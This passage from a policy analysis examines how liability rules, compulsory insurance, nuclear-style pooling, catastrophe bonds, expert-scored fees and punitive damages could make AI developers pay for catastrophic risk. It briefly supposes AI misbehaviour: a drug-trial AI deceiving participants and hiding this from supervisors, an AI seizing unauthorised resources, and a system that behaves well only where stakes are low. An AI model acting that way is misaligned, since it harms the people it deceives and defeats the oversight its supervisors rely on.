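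| Developer's precautions | Expected harm per year | Premium under negligence | Premium under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than usual practice | $20 million | $30.8 million | $30.8 million |
| Usual practice | $10 million | Close to zero | $15.4 million |
| Better than usual practice | $5 million | Close to zero | $7.7 million |

A negligence rule gives careless developers a strong reason to become as careful as the others, but gives no developer a reason to do better. Because courts make mistakes, an insurer would still charge a careful developer some premium. Strict liability rewards every safety improvement, but it also makes careful developers pay for the risk that remains, which may discourage some projects.

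The choice between negligence and strict liability is especially important if there is only one insurer. Under negligence, safety research that raised the usual standard of care would make the insurer's other customers look careless, so the insurer might prefer not to pay for it. Trout's narrow mandate therefore fits much better with strict liability.

Trout also suggests making the developer exclusively liable, as American law does for nuclear operators. A victim would know whom to sue, and insurers could put all their capacity behind one policy. But a hospital using the model would then have less reason to heed the developer's warnings. Exclusive liability makes more sense for a disaster during a developer's own tests than for harm that also depends on how a customer used the model.

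### Smaller developers and the cost

A fixed requirement would be much harder on smaller developers. At 6–10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120–200 million a year. That would add about 4–6% to the yearly AI spending of a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, the FRONTIER Act's top threshold, and 36–60% for one that spends $1 billion over the same period.

Weil is not worried about the cost of insurance, since the industry raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power. He thinks a developer that can't afford the premium for a dangerous practice should change the practice. That is fair if the premium reflects the danger, but if it mostly reflects how little the insurer knows about the risk, the law would favour developers with more money over those with safer practices.

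Trout would exempt most developers or make the required cover grow with a developer's activity. However, small developers have the fewest assets to lose, so they have the least reason to worry about large damages. A spending threshold also becomes less useful if dangerous models get cheaper to train. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would let officials raise the thresholds, but a law meant to address judgment-proof developers, who can't pay the damages they owe, might need lower ones.

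### Lawyers and lobbyists

Schwarcz and Wolff fear that more liability would lead insurers to protect AI companies from lawsuits without making their systems safer. Insurers might hire lawyers early or require symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

An insurer can sometimes profit more from fighting claims than from reducing harm. Suppose a system causes $40 million of expected harm a year and victims can prove half of it, so the insurer expects to pay $20 million. For the same cost, the insurer can hire lawyers who reduce the provable share from half to 30%, or pay for safety work that reduces the harm by 30%. The lawyers cut its expected payout to $12 million and the safety work cuts it to $14 million, so it hires the lawyers.

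Strict liability could reverse the choice, because lawyers could no longer argue that the company had been careful. If victims could prove 90% of the harm and lawyers could reduce that only to 80%, the safety work would save the insurer $10.8 million, compared with $4 million from the lawyers. Lawyers could still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, which is often hard to establish.

Weil's disclosure rule might create a similar problem. If plaintiffs could use an insurer's assessment against the developer, both companies would want it to be vague. Legislators could keep assessments out of lawsuits against the developer while punishing insurers that falsified them.

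Insurers might also lobby for laws that make victims' claims harder to win. Trout doubts this would have much effect, because lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side and a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. He adds that courts tend to award more when the defendant is insured. But the reforms in that study concerned ordinary insurers with many kinds of customers. A mutual owned by a few very rich AI developers would have more at stake in a single law, and its owners already lobby for themselves.

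### Would direct rules be better?

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require reports and transparency, as California's 2025 law on frontier AI does. They accept that regulators, like insurers, struggle to tell which safeguards work, but they expect mandatory reports to help both find out.

Reports alone would not solve the problem of judgment-proof developers. A developer that honestly reported a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm would still have only its own $2 billion at stake. The California law adds little to that, since it caps penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. Weil's plan needs the kind of information that Schwarcz and Wolff want the government to collect, so a legislature could require reports first and insurance later.

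Trout acknowledges that if the government relies on insurers and they seem to be doing the job well, it may never develop expertise of its own. But he argues that private and public regulation can also support each other, as when car insurers lobbied the government to require airbags.

Some direct rules can restrain a developer even if it has few assets. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would need a written finding that the developer could challenge. Under a compulsory insurance law, an insurer could stop a developer's work by refusing to renew its policy. The developer would have to find another insurer, but under Trout's narrow mandate there would probably be only one insurer in total.

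## Who could pay for losses beyond private insurers' capacity?

Requiring developers to buy insurance does not give insurers enough money to cover the largest disasters. Other developers, investors, taxpayers or the victims have to bear the remaining losses. Schemes for sharing these losses differ in who pays and whether anyone still pays less when the risk falls. The schemes that compensate victims most reliably often do little to reward safety.

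### The nuclear scheme

The United States has had such a scheme for nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US nuclear regulator, describes where the money would come from after an accident:

1. The plant's owner buys $500 million of private liability cover for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, every large reactor's owner pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this comes to about $15 billion.
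3. If that runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

A 5% surcharge on the second layer would bring the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing beyond that, and the Act does not specify how Congress would fund further compensation. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be limited to about $48 billion.

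The money could also arrive slowly. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

No accident has yet reached the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million of the $140 million in cover then available.

Premiums for the private layer partly reflect risk. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the regulator (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), insurers consider a reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually matter most, and an owner can do little to change either once the plant is built. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of the coverage limit. The insurers who spoke to Trout would want 6–10% for catastrophic AI cover.

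Because nuclear insurers have so few claims to learn from, they hold about three-quarters of each premium in reserve for ten years, then refund part of it based on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 they returned about 92% of the reserve from 2008. A careful plant owner's refund therefore depends mostly on other owners' claims.

In 2019 each reactor's owner paid only a flat $30,000 for the second layer, mainly to cover administration and possible defaults. Suppose one reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole layer. Its owner's expected cost is $15,800 a year, while the owners of the other 94 reactors together have an expected cost of about $1.5 million, which gives them much more reason to worry about the reactor than its owner has.

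### A version for AI

Suppose five AI developers join a similar scheme, and one of them causes $20 billion of damage. Private insurance pays $0.5 billion. Each developer then pays the maximum of $3 billion, which raises $15 billion. That leaves $4.5 billion for the government to pay or the victims to bear.

If the chance of this disaster is 0.5% a year, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance prevents $50 million of it, but most of the benefit goes to others:

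| Who pays | Share of the $20 billion | Expected yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $0.5 billion | $1.25 million |
| The developer that caused it | $3 billion | $7.5 million |
| The other four developers | $12 billion | $30 million |
| Government or victims | $4.5 billion | $11.25 million |

If the insurer passes on its saving, and loading makes up 35% of the premium, the developer gains about $9.4 million a year in total. The developer will not spend more than that on the safeguard, even though the safeguard is worth $50 million to everyone combined.

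The scheme weakens a rich developer's incentive. Without it, a developer with $20 billion of assets would have to pay for the whole disaster itself, so it would gain the full $50 million. A developer with $1 billion of assets would gain only $2.5 million without the scheme. The scheme strengthens this smaller developer's incentive, but only if somebody makes sure that it can pay its $3 billion share.

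Trout and colleagues suggest an arrangement that avoids the first problem. The developer that caused the disaster would be liable for as much as it could pay, and the rest of the industry would pay the remainder. They combine this with several layers of cover, in which private companies bear the first losses and the government absorbs the excess. The proportions they give are illustrative, so they do not show how much each layer would have to cover.

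They would have the government attach conditions, such as security requirements, disclosure or a contribution to the cost. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. They add that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit. That profit is little evidence of whether the price was high enough, because no accident has been bad enough to reach the government's layer.

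### Why AI losses fit the nuclear model poorly

A nuclear accident happens at one site, and the law makes one operator responsible. American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so the claims all go to that operator. A faulty AI model could instead cause losses at thousands of companies, with different insurers, contracts and kinds of policy.

Who pays would then depend on how an incident is defined. If a fault costs 10,000 companies $2 million each, the total is $20 billion. Counted as one incident, that far exceeds the $0.5 billion of private cover, and all five developers have to contribute. But if each company's loss is a separate incident, none comes close to $0.5 billion, so the other developers pay nothing.

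The small number of developers is another weakness. The AI scheme would lose a fifth of its second layer if one of the five developers went bankrupt, whereas the nuclear scheme's second layer shrinks by about 1% when a reactor leaves. Developers would also owe their payments after a disaster, when investors might refuse to lend them the money.

Weil (2024) objects to the liability cap itself in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so safety there doesn't depend on the owner's fear of paying damages. Because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of catastrophe. The example supports him when the developer is rich, but removing the cap for a poor developer achieves little without an insurer or a guarantee to cover the damages.

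### A developers' mutual

Nuclear operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures their plants. The regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and NEIL is currently the only company that provides it. According to AM Best, NEIL can charge members ten times their annual premium after a large loss. NEIL requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral so that they can pay, and an AI mutual would need a similar rule.

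NEIL also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry inspects its own plants and shares good practice. Trout cites a case in which INPO told a utility's board and the regulator about warnings that managers had ignored. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Operators have a reason besides premiums to care about each other's safety, because an accident at one plant damages the reputation of every other. Trout and colleagues expect accidents to have the same effect in AI, where public opinion is already hostile.

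It is hard to tell how much of the nuclear industry's safety comes from insurance. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that the liability insurers' engineers inspect the same plants as INPO and the government. Each may therefore get credit for what another achieved.

NEIL is also an imperfect precedent because it mostly pays for damage to its members' own property, so its members want it to pay claims promptly. If a mutual insured AI developers against claims from outsiders, its members might want it to contest those claims.

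Collusion is also a bigger danger in AI than in nuclear power. When the utilities set up INPO, most sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share information without helping a competitor. AI developers compete directly, and inspectors might see rivals' unreleased models. Members could use the mutual to agree on more testing before a release, or less. If insurance were compulsory, they could keep out a new competitor by refusing it membership. A government that exempted the mutual from competition law would want inspectors who did not work for any member, and a right of appeal for developers refused membership.

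### The terrorism backstop

After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies. Banks often required this coverage for loans, so construction projects stopped when it disappeared. In 2002 Congress created a backstop, now called the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Under terms that took effect in 2020, an insurer bears its own losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the covered types of insurance. The government pays 80% of losses above that.

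The backstop brought private insurers back. Even the nuclear insurers depend on it, because their policies cover terrorism without exclusions. Arceneaux and colleagues expect that if the programme ended, those insurers would replace each site's separate limit with one limit for the whole industry, as they did after the attacks.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection. Trout and colleagues call it a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has made the insured less careful. The term is slightly too strong, because after an attack the government can recover some of its money through a surcharge on policyholders. But the surcharge rate doesn't depend on how careful a policyholder is.

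The backstop also gives insurers less reason to offer discounts for precautions. Once an insurer's losses have passed its 20% threshold, a precaution that prevents another $1 million of damage saves the insurer only $200,000, so it has no reason to offer a discount based on the other $800,000. An AI backstop with the same terms would have the same effect, unless the government charged for it according to risk.

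### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could also supply the money. A catastrophe bond pays them a high yield, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue such bonds.

A developer would set up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets as collateral, and would pay the investors a yearly coupon, much like a premium. If the disaster covered by the bond happens, the collateral pays for the damage, and if the bond ends without one, the investors get their money back. Unlike a promise from another developer, the collateral is already in place when disaster occurs.

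The contract must define exactly what triggers a payment. One trigger the article considers is a court award, which is accurate but could take years. Another is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of more than a set amount of resources. This would allow quick payment, but the event might happen without causing harm, or a disaster might happen without setting off the trigger. The trigger could also be total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about which developer was responsible but weakens each developer's incentive to reduce risk. A combined trigger could freeze the collateral after a technical failure and release it once a court had confirmed liability.

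*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10–14%, enough to cover that loss and add four to six times as much for taking an uncertain risk. At that rate, five developers each paying $10 million a year could support about $350–500 million of collateral. That would cover at most about a ninth of the $4.5 billion shortfall in the earlier example, but according to the article, the market could eventually reach $3–5 billion.

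The coupon would be a poor estimate of the danger. A 12% coupon could cover an expected loss of 2% a year plus five times that for uncertainty, or an expected loss of 4% plus twice that. Both multiples are within the range of 2–5 that the article gives for past bonds, but the expected loss is twice as high in the second case.

The coupon could also rise for reasons other than safety. A disaster would probably make AI shares fall, so investors who already own them would want a higher yield, and more investors own them when the market is booming. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds, the risk would seem to be higher than developers had assumed, but it could equally be that investors couldn't understand the product. Trout and colleagues think developers know so much more than investors that somebody would still have to inspect and measure the risk before a bond could sell. They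 estimate that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

To reward safety, the AI Frontiers proposal would add a surcharge to each developer's coupon, based on an independent index of its safety practices. If a better score lowered the coupon by two percentage points on $100 million of cover, the developer would save $2 million a year. That could pay for an audit, but probably not for delaying a major release. How well the surcharge rewarded safety would also depend on the judgment of the people who calculate the index.

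### A government fee set by experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover losses beyond private insurers' capacity and charge developers according to the risk. Any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of effective computing power (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would have to participate and pay a fee for each training run.

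A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters could do, and a yearly survey of experts would estimate their probabilities. If the experts gave a training run a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. The government would set the fee scale and keep it unchanged until the next survey. Developers would have to take part in the survey because they know things about their models that nobody else does.

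This is the only scheme here that charges developers for the full expected loss before anything goes wrong. But the fee must also distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Trout criticises the old government fees for nuclear plants, which depended only on a reactor's maximum power, because operators could not lower them by taking more care. His own fee would depend on computing power, and his sample survey question covers any model trained with a given amount. If the survey included only that question, two developers with equally large models would pay the same, whatever their safeguards. To set different fees for them, the survey would also need questions about particular safeguards or developers, and the experts would have to know enough to answer.

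### Paying experts to be honest

Trout proposes scoring experts' answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum because it doesn't require waiting for a disaster to find out who was right. Drazen Prelec of MIT published the method in 2004. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

For example, the survey asks whether a certain model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Experts who have seen a particular warning sign believe it does, and the rest do not. Before looking at their own results, they all think it equally likely that 60% or 20% of experts have seen the sign. Each expert answers yes or no and predicts how many others will say yes.

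An expert who has seen the sign takes having seen it as evidence that the sign is common. The chance that 60% have seen it rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The expert therefore predicts that 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%, will say yes. By the same reasoning, an expert who has not seen the sign predicts 33%.

The score for an answer is:

ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

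Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric one. If everyone else is honest, the scores are:

| Answer | Score if 60% saw the sign | Score if 20% saw it | Score expected by an expert who saw it | Score expected by an expert who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Both kinds of expert expect to score best by telling the truth. An expert who saw the sign thinks others will underestimate how many people saw it, and so expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

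### How participants might cheat

A developer that pays the fee has a reason to hide what it knows. In the example, an expert who saw the sign loses about 0.3 points by lying. If the lie lowers the developer's fee by $1 million, the government would have to pay more than $3.3 million a point to make honesty worthwhile. Trout's other solution is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The developer then gains nothing by understating the risk, but it might exaggerate it to raise competitors' fees.

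The method can reward lying if enough experts collude. Suppose 60 of 100 experts have seen the sign, but 30 of those agree to say no, so only 30% say yes. If the predictions stay the same, "no" earns 0.22 points and "yes" loses 0.35, which penalises the 30 experts who truthfully said yes. Trout would make independent experts the great majority of respondents, fine collusion heavily and pay whistleblowers.

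He would also ban developers from polling experts just before the survey. If everyone had seen a poll in which 60% said yes, they would all predict 60%. When 60% then said yes, no answer would be surprisingly common, and both would score zero.

Even if nobody cheats, the method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, and their beliefs may be wrong. If none of them has thought of a danger, the fee won't account for it. Trout says the studies so far fit the theory, but he wants more tests and would give the programme an expiry date.

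### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout wants some of the fees to pay for safety research. Each developer has little reason to fund research that its competitors can use, so the government would add to developers' contributions through quadratic financing. The government would add up the square roots of the contributions to a project, then square the result to get the project's total funding.

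If five developers give a project $1 million each, the square roots of their contributions are 1,000 each and add up to 5,000. The project receives 5,000², or $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the project receives only $5 million. The formula therefore favours research that several developers expect to use.

It also gives developers a reason to cheat. A developer that split its $5 million among five front companies would collect the $20 million for a project that only it wants. Five developers could also agree to support each other's projects, even if only one of them wants each project. Trout would guard against both, but expects projects to need little other vetting because developers would choose research that lowers their fees.

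### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk through the courts. Because a developer couldn't pay for a large enough catastrophe after it happened, courts would award punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

In one hypothetical case, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, hides this from its supervisors, and causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. The ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. It awards each participant another $20 million to make the developer pay for that risk.

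If developers expected to owe punitive damages, they would have a reason to prevent catastrophes before any lawsuit, and an insurer that covered those damages would include their expected cost in the premium. But some states, including California, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. In those states the developer would have to pay them itself, and a developer with few assets could mostly ignore that risk.

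The award in the example may also be too small. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. If only one in 20 equally dangerous deployments led to a near miss that somebody could sue over, an award of $2 billion would average $100 million per deployment. For the average to reach $2 billion, the award would have to be $40 billion, which many developers couldn't pay.

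Existing law is another obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the ordinary damages, such as the multiple of 200 in this example. Weil thinks legislatures or state courts could change these rules. Trout doubts that courts could consistently estimate the link between a small harm and a catastrophe.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury would at least know how one system had failed. This gives the jury an advantage over Trout's experts, who have to answer before anything has gone wrong. But the jury's information comes later, and only from failures that lead to lawsuits.

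Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophes. For instance, a developer could train its system to behave well in drug trials, but the system might still deceive people when more was at stake. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and proposes making damages depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm also makes the catastrophe less likely. Some catastrophes may give no warning, and Weil accepts that his method would work badly for those.

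### Harms that no payment could repair

If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no one to compensate and no court to order payment, so government backstops and payments from other developers would be worthless. The price of a catastrophe bond would not reflect this risk, because investors who died would be no worse off for having owned the bond.

Only a charge that developers pay beforehand could reflect the risk of extinction, because neither insurers nor the government could pay for it afterwards. Trout notes that his programme could be seen as a tax on the harm that developers may cause others, and for extinction it could only be a tax. Courts could also make developers pay beforehand by awarding damages for a near miss, if one happened first.

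A charge equal to the expected loss could be enormous. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, the lives of the world's 8 billion people are worth about $100 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all has an expected cost of about $100 billion. At one in a billion, the expected cost is about $100 million, which a large developer could pay. Surveys of experts cannot reliably distinguish between those two probabilities, so the choice between a fee and a ban would rest mostly on a guess.
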